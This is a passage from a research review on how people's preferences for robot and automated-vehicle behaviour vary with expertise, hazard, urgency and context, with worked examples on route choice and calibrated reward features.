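Trust can also differ between operators who have the same aims. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked 45 people to search 100 houses, with a bonus for finishing quickly and keeping a soldier healthy. They grouped the participants by their average trust and by how well a model could predict changes in it. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed predictably with the quality of the robot's advice. "Disbelievers" were also predictable, but their trust stayed low. "Oscillators" changed their trust quickly and were hard to predict.

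Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three types among 130 people who worked with an automated threat detector: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. All three appeared whatever the detector's reliability.

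A disbeliever's low trust is therefore weak evidence that the robot is behaving wrongly. Suppose such an operator wants the city robot to drive carefully, and it already does. If the robot changed its behaviour in response to the low trust, it could stop driving carefully.

### Novices who intervene early

Experience affects how people supervise a robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. In each system, participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. Until then, they all saw the same recorded run, in which the robot got into difficulty at a place the researchers had chosen.

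The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate participants, who knew something about robotics but were new to the simulator, and the five experienced users. The intermediate and experienced groups waited until closer to the planned failure. The novices may have had different preferences, such as accepting less coverage to avoid watching the robot struggle. Or they may have had the same preferences as the others but not known how often the robot could free itself.

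The reasons participants gave suggest that their knowledge of the robot affected when they intervened. Novices mentioned visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. An intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue" by itself. One experienced user regretted stepping in because the robot had seemed about to correct itself. Some novices later started to intervene when they thought the robot was being inefficient.

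Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much more ground the robot would cover. Intermediate and experienced participants improved on what the robot achieved alone, but novices made no significant difference. All participants had been asked to maximise coverage, so a novice who understood the robot would have had good reason to wait. The novices did not seem to realise this. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate participants 4.2.

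More experienced operators did not always intervene usefully. In one tunnel system, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help, because its only serious mistake came near the end and few participants spotted it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some novices how often the robot recovers unaided and how long it usually takes. If they then waited as long as experienced users, lack of knowledge would explain the difference. If they still intervened early, the cause would look more like preference. The answer affects what the robot should do, because an operator who dislikes watching the robot struggle may want it to ask for help sooner, whereas one who doesn't know its abilities may only need a message that it is still trying.

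When Jiang and colleagues asked participants directly, most wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice a problem, and expertise had no significant effect on this preference. The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks, because the study had only five experienced users and its statistical analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four.

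### Drivers who don't want a car that drives like them

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the way people drive shows how they want a vehicle to drive. Fifteen students each drove a simulated route with lane changes, merging and junctions. On a later day they returned as passengers and experienced four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale jerks so that participants would not recognise their own driving, and did not tell them it was included.

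Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, with differences such as longer gaps to other cars and slower turns. But they thought they were choosing their own style. On each driving task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they considered closest to theirs, while between 46% and 67% misidentified their own. The style people thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One person, riding in a car that copied their own lane change, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

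The preference for defensive driving was not uniform, and separate analyses found a significant difference on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several people had driven more defensively than the car meant to be defensive, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Basu and colleagues could identify only the best of the four styles on offer, which may not have been anyone's ideal.

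Later studies mostly found that people don't want a car to drive the way they do. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) had 32 people compare four styles on simulated rural roads. They found a preference for a more passive style and no support for the idea that people like a car to imitate them. *MAVERIC* (2023) also found that people often did not prefer their own style, and that personality could explain part of the difference. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) found that drivers generally wanted cruise control to keep a larger gap than they kept themselves, though this depended on their driving style. Drivers felt less safe when the gap did not match what they wanted.

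In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted an automated car's settings while riding in it. Compared with their own driving, the car on their chosen settings drove more slowly and smoothly, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Some of this may be due to the software, since an automated controller is likely to hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings.

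This shared preference for caution weakens the case for different rules for different people. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones, although aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did. A rule to drive carefully would therefore suit both groups. However, the people whom Shah and colleagues studied chose settings ranging from conservative to fairly assertive, so a single careful setting would not have been everyone's favourite. Passengers in a simulator also have no parcel to deliver on time, so caution may appeal to them more than it would to the operator of the city robot.

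### What this means for asking people

The participants in the experiment by Basu and colleagues could say which driving style they liked once they had experienced it, but they could not reliably say how it compared with their own. They may have believed that they drove more defensively than they did, or they may have assumed that whichever style they liked must be theirs. Either way, their descriptions of their own driving would be a poor guide to what they wanted. An engineer who asked them whether a car should drive as they do might well be told "yes", copy their driving and produce a car they disliked.

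It is safer to let people compare behaviours they have just experienced. The designer of the city robot would learn more by showing an operator a fast run and a careful run than by asking whether they are cautious. The comparison should also be realistic, because an operator who sees how close the robot comes to obstacles but not how late it arrives may choose more caution than they would want at work.

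Inaccurate self-reports may also have affected the search experiments. The robot estimated what students wanted from their choices, but the researchers scored team performance using the weights that students had reported on a slider before each mission. If students misjudged their own priorities, as the passengers misjudged their driving, the scores did not quite reflect what they wanted. Learning from choices avoids this problem but depends on the model of how people choose. If someone rejects the armoured robot because they misread the drone's report, the robot will underestimate how much they care about their health.

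## How task, hazard and emergency change what is wanted

Floyd and colleagues expected the same operator to want the city robot to drive differently with hazardous cargo or in an emergency, but they did not test this. Other researchers have varied the task, the hazard or the time available. Most of these studies measured people's trust, how closely they supervised a machine, or their own driving. Few measured which robot behaviour people preferred.

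### Changes in trust and changes in preference

Suppose two operators rate their trust in the city robot from 1 to 7 after a fast drive and after a careful one, and their ratings are the same with ordinary cargo but differ with hazardous cargo.

| Operator and cargo | Fast drive | Careful drive | More trusted drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operators, ordinary cargo | 6 | 5 | Fast |
| First operator, hazardous cargo | 4 | 3 | Fast |
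| Second operator, hazardous cargo | 3 | 5 | Careful |

The hazardous cargo lowers both operators' trust in the fast drive, but the first operator still trusts it more than the careful one. Only the second operator's ranking of the two drives changes, and the premise that preferences change with circumstances depends on such changes in ranking. To find them, an experimenter has to observe the same person with at least two behaviours in at least two circumstances.

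Trust ratings are also an imperfect measure of preferences. An operator may trust the careful drive more and still want the fast one because the parcel is late. And trust can change while an operator's priorities stay fixed. In the simulated search missions, for example, a mismatch between the robot's weights and the soldier's unchanged weights lowered trust more when the town had more threats.

Danger can also affect how much an operator relies on the robot. An operator who watches the robot more closely when it carries acid may still be content with how it drives.

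### Drone missions and household chores

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* reports the largest of the experiments on tasks, an online study of 400 people. Each played a game with a drone that searched for targets, mapped terrain and fought fires. Half believed that a robot chose where the drone went and half believed that another player did, but the same software chose for everyone. Before each flight, participants said where they would send the drone and where they expected it to go. In the search mission, they then either left the decision to the robot or other player, or gave up some points to take over.

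People learned what their drone was like from that mission, in which it had to choose between two locations with different weather and numbers of targets. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A poor one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Some drones of each kind chose the location with more targets even when they were likely to fail, while others avoided the risk.

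Mapping needed the same ability to work in bad weather, but the choice was between covering a wide area roughly and a small area accurately. Fire-fighting needed a new ability but again involved a trade-off between risk and reward. Participants again chose whether to delegate. They did not see the results of these two missions, so they had to rely on what they had learned while searching.

People seem to carry over beliefs about a robot's ability from one task to another separately from beliefs about its aims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 200 people who thought they had a robot changed their rating of its ability by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Their ratings of what it was trying to achieve changed more for mapping (0.22) than for fire-fighting (0.16), which involved the same kind of gamble as searching. These differences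 are small but statistically significant.

People were more likely to let the drone decide when its attitude to risk seemed to match their own. According to the study's statistical model, which pools the missions, a cautious participant's odds of delegating to a drone they consider fully risk-taking are about a sixth of their odds with one they consider fully cautious. For a participant who prefers risk, the odds are about nine times as high with the risk-taking drone. If both participants delegated to a cautious drone half the time, the cautious one would delegate to a risk-taking drone about 14% of the time, and the one who prefers risk about 90% of the time.

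An operator may therefore be right to leave one mission to a robot and keep control of the next. But these participants were deciding who should choose, and the analysis does not compare what the same person wanted the drone to do on different missions. Someone who preferred the riskier location when searching may have preferred it when fighting fires too. The study also found that people who thought they were working with another player reported more trust than those paired with a robot, but did not delegate significantly more often.

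*Preserving Sense of Agency* comes closer to measuring preferences, because the same 21 people ranked the same four robots for several tasks. All were aged 18 to 34, and most were women. The options were a fully autonomous robot, one the participants would teach by demonstration, one a professional would operate remotely, and one they would operate themselves. The researchers analysed the answers for six household tasks. For each task, participants also rated how serious the consequences could be and how involved they would want to be.

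Participants generally wanted to be more involved in tasks that they rated, on average, as riskier. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, they preferred the autonomous robot and the one they could teach, and most often ranked the two remotely operated robots last. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, their first choice was overwhelmingly the robot they would operate themselves ("I only trust myself here," one wrote), and the autonomous one came last.

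This large change in preference concerns who controls the robot, not how fast or carefully it moves. The link between risk and desired involvement comes from a comparison of six averages, for which the researchers report no statistical test. The tasks also differed in more than risk. When the task was playing a board game with their ill mother, some participants wanted a person in control because she might feel less lonely. Another participant thought that having a professional feed the dog by remote control would be like hiring a pet sitter. For trivial chores, some ranked the professional low because they did not want to waste that person's time.

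A cleaner comparison would keep the task the same and change only the hazard, for example by asking about the same snack for a child with allergies and a child without. Participants would also need to try the robots, which they only imagined in this study. Some ranked the robot they would control themselves lower because they doubted they could operate it well, and an hour's practice might have changed their minds.

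### Hazard and the time people spend on safety

Psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin kept the task the same and varied the danger. In their virtual-reality experiment, 65 people repaired transmitters on another planet. For each repair, they walked out of a capsule along a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. The planet's atmosphere could damage the ramp unless they first applied the right protective coating. If they got this wrong and did not return quickly enough, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

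An automated assistant helped them choose the coating. For 31 people it only narrowed down the possible problems, so they still had to take readings. For the other 34 it gave a full diagnosis and named the ingredients. The assistant was always right, but the researchers did not reveal this and asked everyone to check its advice. Each person made 16 repairs at each height. Like hazardous cargo in the formula for the two routes through the city, the greater height raises the penalty for an accident without making one more likely.

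Participants rated the high ramp as riskier. Height had no significant effect on how much they trusted the assistant, but it did affect how much they relied on it. People who received a full diagnosis checked more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about 43 seconds over each repair instead of 39. They checked less as they got used to the assistant, but mainly on the low ramp. Those who had to take readings anyway checked about the same number at both heights.

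People seem to have given up some speed for safety when a mistake would have been worse, since checking takes time. The operator who prefers speed but takes the slow route with hazardous cargo makes the same choice. However, participants may have spent part of the four seconds walking more carefully. The assistant also behaved the same way at both heights, so participants never chose between a quick assistant and a careful one. They may have been satisfied with its work and just wanted to be sure of it. The sample may also understate the effect of height, because the psychologists turned away one person with a severe fear of heights and another quit after first seeing the drop.

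In Suresh, Taylor and colleagues' *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), 82 people chose between quicker and safer routes. The participants, aged 21 to 32 and mostly in engineering, imagined shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paths to the milk took 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and the quicker ones passed more sick people. Finishing sooner would bring better tips and ratings. Over nine trials, the researchers varied how ill the sick people were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper.

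People leaned slightly towards speed, with an average choice of 0.60 on a scale where the slowest path scored 0, the middle one 0.5 and the quickest 1. Yet afterwards they said they had given more weight to risk (59%) than to time (41%). These answers don't necessarily conflict, since someone who cares more about infection than time can still take the quick path when infection is unlikely. But an engineer who saw only the percentages might have expected more people to choose the slow path.

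The range of individual averages is more relevant to whether preferences change. At least one person took the slowest path in all nine trials, and at least one took the quickest every time, so the changing risk made no difference to their choices. Other people's averages are harder to interpret because Suresh and colleagues do not report the choices trial by trial. A score of 0.5 could come from someone who switched between the quick and slow paths as the risk changed, or from someone who always took the middle path.

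People's scores on questionnaires about their general appetite for risk and sense of urgency had little connection with the paths they took. The choice of path may depend more on the occasion than on temperament, or general questionnaires may just be poor measures of what people want in a supermarket.

No participant's choices matched a calculation of expected risk in all nine trials, either. The city robot's cost formula also multiplies a penalty by a probability, so even a designer who knew an operator's weights might misjudge how dangerous the cargo must be before that operator would switch to the slow route. The experiment does not test the effect of urgency, because the reward for finishing quickly was the same in every trial. The shoppers were also choosing a path for themselves rather than for a robot, with their own health at stake.

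### Driving styles in different traffic situations

In *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) tested two driving styles on the same people in several situations, a design that can show whether the style people trust more changes with the situation. They drove 18 people around a closed test track in what the passengers believed was a self-driving car, but a professional driver was controlling it from the back seat. On one run the car drove defensively, accelerating and braking gently and keeping well away from other road users. On the other it drove aggressively, braking up to about three times as hard and keeping closer to them. Passengers rated their trust from 1 to 7 immediately after each of seven traffic situations.

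| Situation | Median trust, defensive | Median trust, aggressive | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Overtaking a moving car | 5 | 5 | No |
| Driving through a roundabout | 6 | 6 | No |
| Stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing | 6 | 5 | No |
| Stopping at an automatic barrier | 6.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Passing a cyclist | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Passing an oncoming car | 6 | 6 | No |

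The defensive style's median trust rating was at least as high as the aggressive style's in every situation. By this measure, a car that always drove defensively would have earned at least as much trust as one that switched style to suit the traffic. That counts against the idea that most passengers changed which style they trusted more from one situation to the next.

The results are weaker evidence about whether driving style matters more in some situations than in others. Ekman and colleagues analysed each situation separately and found significant differences between the styles in three of the seven. But the gap at the pedestrian crossing may have been similar to the gap at the barrier and missed significance by chance. A direct test would compare the size of the gap across situations, and 18 people may be too few to detect a change. Which style people experienced first also affected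 their scores in three situations.

Passengers' comments in interviews after the drives were more mixed. At the pedestrian crossing, several comments favoured the aggressive car because it stopped completely, which passengers took as consideration for the person waiting. The defensive car tended to keep rolling, and afterwards it drifted slightly over the centre line. When overtaking, the aggressive car seemed jerky, but one passenger complained that the defensive one drove "sort of like a grandmother". That passenger also called the defensive style sluggish in general and sometimes wanted to feel the car accelerate, so the complaint may reflect a taste for livelier driving as well as the danger of overtaking slowly.

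These comments suggest that people may want a combination that neither style offered, such as the defensive car's wide gap around a cyclist and the aggressive car's full stop for a pedestrian. Ekman and colleagues had the aggressive car stop completely and the defensive one keep rolling, and the two styles also differed in acceleration, gear changes and distance. At the barrier, where nobody was waiting to cross, the defensive car scored slightly higher. So the value of a full stop may depend on whether a person is there to see it, although that is a guess from a few interviews and two sets of scores.

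Passengers' worries also depended on the situation. Around the pedestrian and the cyclist, they talked about harm to someone else, and one pointed out that hitting a traffic light would not have hurt anybody. When the car was overtaking, they worried about themselves. When it met another vehicle on a straight road, the task seemed so easy that they hardly noticed how the car was driving. For the same reason, an operator who has watched the city robot only on empty avenues may have no settled view about how it should pass a cyclist.

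### What people do when they are in a hurry

The clearest evidence on urgency comes from people driving themselves. In *The Use of a Driving Simulator to Determine How Time Pressures Impact Driver Aggressiveness*, Knodler, Samuel and Fitzpatrick (2017) divided 36 drivers into three groups of 12. The first group drove normally. The researchers offered the other two groups $30 for finishing on time without a crash or a speeding ticket, and $15 otherwise. The "hurried" group had 16 minutes, which only the slower drivers in the first group had exceeded. The "very hurried" group had 14 minutes, which only the fastest drivers in the first group had beaten.

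| Measure | Normal | Hurried | Very hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed near pedestrian crossings (mph) | 39.8 | 41.1 | 46.6 |
| Average gap accepted when turning across traffic (seconds) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Drivers who overtook a slow truck | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 11 |
| Yellow lights driven through | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 15 of 22 |

The very hurried drivers differed significantly from the normal drivers on all four measures. The hurried drivers fell between these two groups on every measure, but with 12 people in each group, their differences from the normal drivers were not significant. The two deadlines were only two minutes apart, so a robot could not predict how much more risk its operator would take if its only information was that the operator was "in a hurry".

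Because different people drove in each group, the comparison cannot show how any one driver would change under pressure. The speeds recorded along the route are more informative. At the first checkpoint, the very hurried drivers were not significantly faster than the normal ones. An on-screen message then showed the very hurried drivers how much of their time they had used, and by the next checkpoint they had sped up significantly. The normal drivers kept a steady speed over the same stretch. The very hurried drivers therefore changed how they drove within a few minutes, after reading a message that an observer outside the car could not have seen.

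The payments probably exaggerated the effect. A crash cost a driver $15, the same as arriving late, whereas on a real road a crash is far worse than a few minutes' delay. Knodler and colleagues therefore set the weight on collisions unusually low relative to the weight on time. Real drivers in a hurry may well speed up too, but by less.

In *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity*, Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) had 54 people, 46 of them men, drive a 6.9-kilometre route through a town at their own pace in a simulator in Delft. The same people then drove it again with instructions to finish in 80% of their first time, while a recorded passenger complained about being late. They drove significantly faster under time pressure, and their hearts beat faster.

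This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the case of an operator who is usually careful but wants speed in an emergency. However, everyone did the calm drive first, so some of the increase may have come from knowing the route and the simulator better. The researchers had also more or less told people to speed up, and they describe the change in speed as essentially a check that the instructions had worked. The result shows that people will drive faster when asked, but not how much faster they would choose to drive if they knew only that the trip was urgent.

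Both studies also leave open whether people want a machine to drive for them the way they drive themselves. Basu and colleagues' passengers preferred a more defensive style than their own. A hurried person who would turn through a gap of 6.7 seconds might be alarmed if a car did the same with them inside, but might not be alarmed if a delivery robot did, since they would not be in it. It is still unknown whether haste changes what people want from a robot as much as it changes their own driving.

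### Robots in the way during a fire

In Zhou, Hunt and Bode's *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), 56 people, all under 35, ranked four robot behaviours after playing a game in which they escaped from a hotel after a fire alarm. They left along a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, and had only to get past the four robots in it. The robots gave no directions, unlike the robot guide in a 2016 fire-alarm experiment. Each participant met the robots four times, once with each behaviour.

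| Behaviour | What the robots did | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled over to the side, or into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
| Line escape | Moved along the edge of the corridor with the flow of people | 2.25 |
| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Took the direct route down the middle of the corridor | 3.55 |

The order was statistically robust, and people agreed much more here than in most of the studies of driving style. Participants found the robots that took the shortest path the most obstructive and the most selfish, which complicates the simple rule that robots should hurry in an emergency. Floyd and colleagues' operator wants speed because the robot is doing something for them, but these evacuees did not benefit from the robots' speed and wanted a clear corridor. An operator waiting for medicine and a bystander in the same burning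 building could want opposite things from the same robot.

Some of the dislike may have come from a safety feature. Every robot halved its speed when a person came within five metres and stopped within 1.5 metres. In such a narrow corridor, a robot driving down the middle would probably have stopped in front of the person trying to pass it. Participants might have judged a robot less harshly if it had left the building quickly without stopping in front of them.

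Zhou and colleagues also varied the surroundings. Half of the participants had a corridor with niches that a robot could fit into comfortably, and the other half had a plain corridor. When the robots hid in niches, people felt calmer and passed them at a minimum distance of 1.66 metres on average, compared with 0.81 metres in the plain corridor. When the robots moved along the edge and ignored the niches, people felt more delayed than in the plain corridor, although their recorded movements did not differ significantly. The researchers think people expected robots that seemed able to steer to use an obvious hiding place.

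The niches affected how people felt about particular behaviours but did not significantly change how they ranked them. Hiding was the favourite in both corridors. This resembles the case of the first operator in the invented example, whose trust changed while the order stayed the same. But each participant saw only one corridor, so the comparison is between groups, and some individuals might have ranked the behaviours differently in the other corridor.

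More importantly, the fire alarm sounded in every trial, so the experiment cannot show whether the emergency influenced the ranking. People carrying suitcases to their rooms might also want robots to move aside, and might dislike being blocked just as much. If the ranking stayed the same without the alarm, a designer could write a single rule for narrow corridors that ignores emergencies. If people were happy for the robots to take the shortest path when there was no alarm, the rule would have to depend on whether there was an emergency. Running the same game with no alarm in half of each person's trials would be enough to find out.

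### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the hazard of a robot's cargo, or the urgency of its job, for the same operators and measured how fast they want the robot to go. The reversals that Floyd and colleagues described are plausible, and people do slow down when a fall would be worse and speed up when they are late. But nobody seems to have shown directly that an operator who wants a robot to carry a box of books fast will want it to carry a drum of acid slowly.

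The closest studies each have a different limitation. In the household survey, people's rankings changed with the task, but they were ranking ways of controlling a robot. The passengers on the Swedish test track experienced two driving styles in several situations, but they rated trust rather than preference and had no deadline or cargo. The drivers in Delft experienced different levels of urgency, but they did the driving themselves and were told to go faster.

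An experiment to fill the gap would let operators practise until they knew how each speed setting affected arrival time and the number of collisions. They would then choose a setting for each of a series of deliveries, with cargo and deadline varied independently and in random order. The robot would have to work equally well throughout, since operators might otherwise slow it down only because it had become unreliable. The researchers would ask about trust separately, to distinguish operators who had become nervous about every setting from those who now wanted a different one.

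The range of cargo tested also matters. In the worked example of the two routes, the speed-minded operator stayed on the fast route after a modest increase in the collision penalty. Similarly, an experiment that compared books with slightly more fragile books might find no change, which would reveal little about how operators would treat acid. Testing increasingly hazardous cargo, such as laundry, glass, fuel and acid, would show where each operator switches, if at all.

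Paying participants is a harder problem. If the researchers fine people $1 for spilling books and $10 for spilling acid, those who slow down may only be responding to the fines, so their behavior would not show what they want. Without fines, participants may claim to be more careful than they would be at work. One solution, used by the Berlin psychologists, is to make a mistake frightening but harmless. Another would be to recruit people who already direct robots for a living and bring their own standards to the task.

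The analysis would also have to separate real changes from careless choices. Suppose 40 operators each make an ordinary delivery and a hazardous one, and 15 of them choose a different speed for the hazardous one. If they were choosing carelessly, about as many should speed up as slow down. A split as uneven as 12 who slow down and 3 who speed up would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. Repeating both deliveries on another day would show which operators make the same change again. The 25 who did not change would be just as important to a designer, because one fixed speed would suit each of them for both kinds of cargo.

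## Whether the preference changes or only what it requires

An operator who sends books by the fast route and acid by the slow one may have the same priorities in both cases, and choose differently only because they know that a crash with acid would do more damage. Or their priorities may change with the context. If only the facts vary, a formula that the designer wrote before deployment could pick the right route even for cargo nobody had thought of, as long as the robot can find out the facts. If the priorities vary too, the formula will sometimes be wrong however much information the robot has about the cargo.

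### Stable tastes and different facts

In the route example, with *a* as the time weight and *c* as the collision weight, *c*/*a* is the delay in seconds that an operator would accept to avoid one certain collision. The fast route is better whenever *c*/*a* is below about 1,333. This threshold, the switching ratio, is the time the slow route adds (120 seconds) divided by the collision risk it removes (0.09), so it depends only on the two routes. The rule gives the correct route for all four deliveries in the example, which had *c*/*a* values of 200, 5,000, 2,000 and 200.

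The rule doesn't yet show that anyone's tastes stayed the same, because each operator's *c*/*a* changed between deliveries. To show that, *c*/*a* has to be split into a taste and some facts:

*c*/*a* = *k* × damage from a collision / cost of a second's delay

Here *k* is how heavily the operator weighs damage against delay. Suppose a collision does 200 units of damage with ordinary cargo and 5,000 with hazardous cargo, and each second of delay counts as 1 unit normally and 10 in an emergency. If *k* stays at 1 for the speed-minded operator and 10 for the cautious one, the formula reproduces all four values. It also gives values for four deliveries that the original example left out.

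| Delivery | Speed-minded operator (*k* = 1) | Cautious operator (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cargo | 200, fast | 2,000, slow |
| Hazardous cargo | 5,000, slow | 50,000, slow |
| Ordinary cargo, emergency | 20, fast | 200, fast |
| Hazardous cargo, emergency | 500, fast | 5,000, slow |

In the last row the operators want different routes, and the robot could work that out without having seen either of them handle acid in an emergency. The stable-taste account is attractive because the robot needs only one number for each operator, plus facts about the delivery, to predict what the operator would want in situations nobody has asked them about.

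The best-known general defence of stable tastes is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include the cost of people's time. They call appeals to changed tastes a "convenient crutch" for analysts who have run out of explanations.

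People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had treated this as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that people want the appreciation of music, which they produce from listening time and skill. Each hour of listening builds skill, so the next hour yields more appreciation. The same amount of appreciation then takes less time to produce, and people consume more of something when it takes less to get.

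The same reasoning applies to an operator who has watched the city robot for months and can now tell when it is about to clip a kerb. This operator may allow faster drives than before without caring any less about collisions, because they can stop the robot in time. The novices who intervened early in the tunnel study may have been the reverse case, since they didn't know how often the robot could free itself.

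Stigler and Becker go further and argue that tastes hardly differ between people either. On that view, *k* would itself reflect facts. For example, the cautious operator might pay for repairs out of their own budget while the speed-minded one does not. If so, swapping their budget arrangements should also swap the routes they choose.

They concede that their thesis has no direct proof, and propose to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. But anyone can defend the claim that tastes are stable by adding another variable to the formula, or by supposing that something unobserved has changed. If the formula needs such a defence after every surprise, it predicts nothing. For a robot, the account is useful only where it can detect the relevant facts or somebody will tell it. For example, a robot can read a hazard label on a drum, but it has no way to know that the operator has just remembered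 last year's spill.

The virtual-reality experiment with the high and low ramps fits the account fairly well, since people who received a full diagnosis checked it more carefully when a fall would be worse. The pandemic shoppers' choices fit it less well, because no shopper consistently followed a calculation of expected risk. People may have stable preferences and still combine the facts in ways a simple formula doesn't capture.

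### Stable priorities and features that matter more or less

A robot arm carrying a spoon across a kitchen can pass over the stove when it is cold but should keep away when it is hot. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu) uses this example and argues that the person's general preference for safety over efficiency hasn't changed, but the distance from the stove has become more important. The paper calls this a change in the saliency of a feature, which here is the distance from the stove.

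This changing-importance account is close to the stable-taste account, but it leaves more for the robot to learn. An engineer could estimate the damage from an acid spill without consulting the operator, whereas how much a stove's heat should matter is partly up to the person in the kitchen. One of the 12 people in the study made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula, and another, without mentioning heat, described a circle around the stove that the hand should stay out of.

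Their method replaces the plain distance from the stove with a calibrated feature, a score between 0 and 1 that takes both distance and heat into account. A small neural network learns this score from the user's answers. For the simulated users in their first experiments, the researchers wrote the correct score themselves. With distance and heat both on scales from 0 to 1, it was

score = (distance + 1)² + 2 × (heat − 1)² − 3

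They set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. When the stove was off, every position scored 1.

Suppose the robot can take a short path at a distance of 0.8 or a detour at a distance of 1. The stove feature has a reward weight of 10, and the detour costs 4 points in lost time. (The weight and the time penalty are invented, but the scores come from the formula.)

| Stove | Score on short path | Score on detour | Total for short path | Total for detour | Better path |
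|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 | Short |
| Half heat | 0.74 | 1 | 7.4 | 6 | Short |
| Full heat | 0.24 | 1 | 2.4 | 6 | Detour |

The robot changes its path at full heat although the weight is 10 throughout.

If a robot saw only choices between whole paths, it couldn't tell this apart from a change in the weight, because only the product of weight and score affects the total. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore show the user two scenes and ask in which one the robot "better respects" the distance from the stove given the context. The scenes can differ in the stove's heat as well as the position of the robot's hand. The user picks a scene or says they are equal, and is supposed to ignore time, spillages and everything else.

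To turn these answers into scores, the researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of picking the first scene as

*P* = e^(*β* × *score 1*) / (e^(*β* × *score 1*) + e^(*β* × *score 2*))

This has the same form as the formula for *q* in the search mission. *β* sets how closely the user's choices follow the scores. When *β* is 0, the user picks at random. The simulated users have a *β* of 20, so when two scenes' scores differ by 0.1, they choose the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual answers as probable as possible. The user's answers to ordinary questions about which behaviour they prefer overall then determine the weights.

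With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many of these ordinary questions as rival methods to predict preferences equally well on a new task. In the most favourable set-up, it predicted 80% of preferences correctly after five questions, compared with 65% for the best rival. When all three features in a set-up depended on context, its lead was between four and nine percentage points.

The tenfold saving doesn't count the preparation. Each calibrated feature first took 100 of the narrower questions, and the rival methods also got as many preparatory questions. The method therefore suits an operator who gives a robot many different jobs in the same surroundings, where what it learns about stoves stays useful. The simulated users also had constant weights, and context affected them only through the features, as the method assumes, so its success with them doesn't show that real people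 are like this.

The 12 real participants answered 100 questions about the stove and 100 about how far a sharp utensil should be from a person. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature on a combined scale from 4 to 28. The version that ignored context averaged 12.3. Those trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. The first 50 answers, which took about five minutes, produced most of the benefit.

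These ratings show that people can teach a robot how context matters to them, but the comparison was a weak test. Participants had been told to think about heat or sharpness, and the lowest-rated version didn't account for either. They also judged coloured points on a screen instead of a moving robot. And the study didn't check whether their balance between safety and speed stayed the same as the stove heated up, which is the assumption behind the method's reputation for efficiency.

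The wording of the question is another weak point, because one person might take "better respects" to mean "is farther away" and another might take it to mean "is far enough away to be safe". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings guide the training of a language model. One rater considers an answer "helpful" if it is informative, and another if it is emotionally supportive. Each person may answer consistently, so asking the same question twice wouldn't expose the misunderstanding.

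### Preferences that people make as they choose

So far this report has assumed that the operator already has a ranking of the options, which the robot has to discover. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no such ranking for complex and unfamiliar choices, and that they form one on the spot. He thinks the evidence on preferences supports this view.

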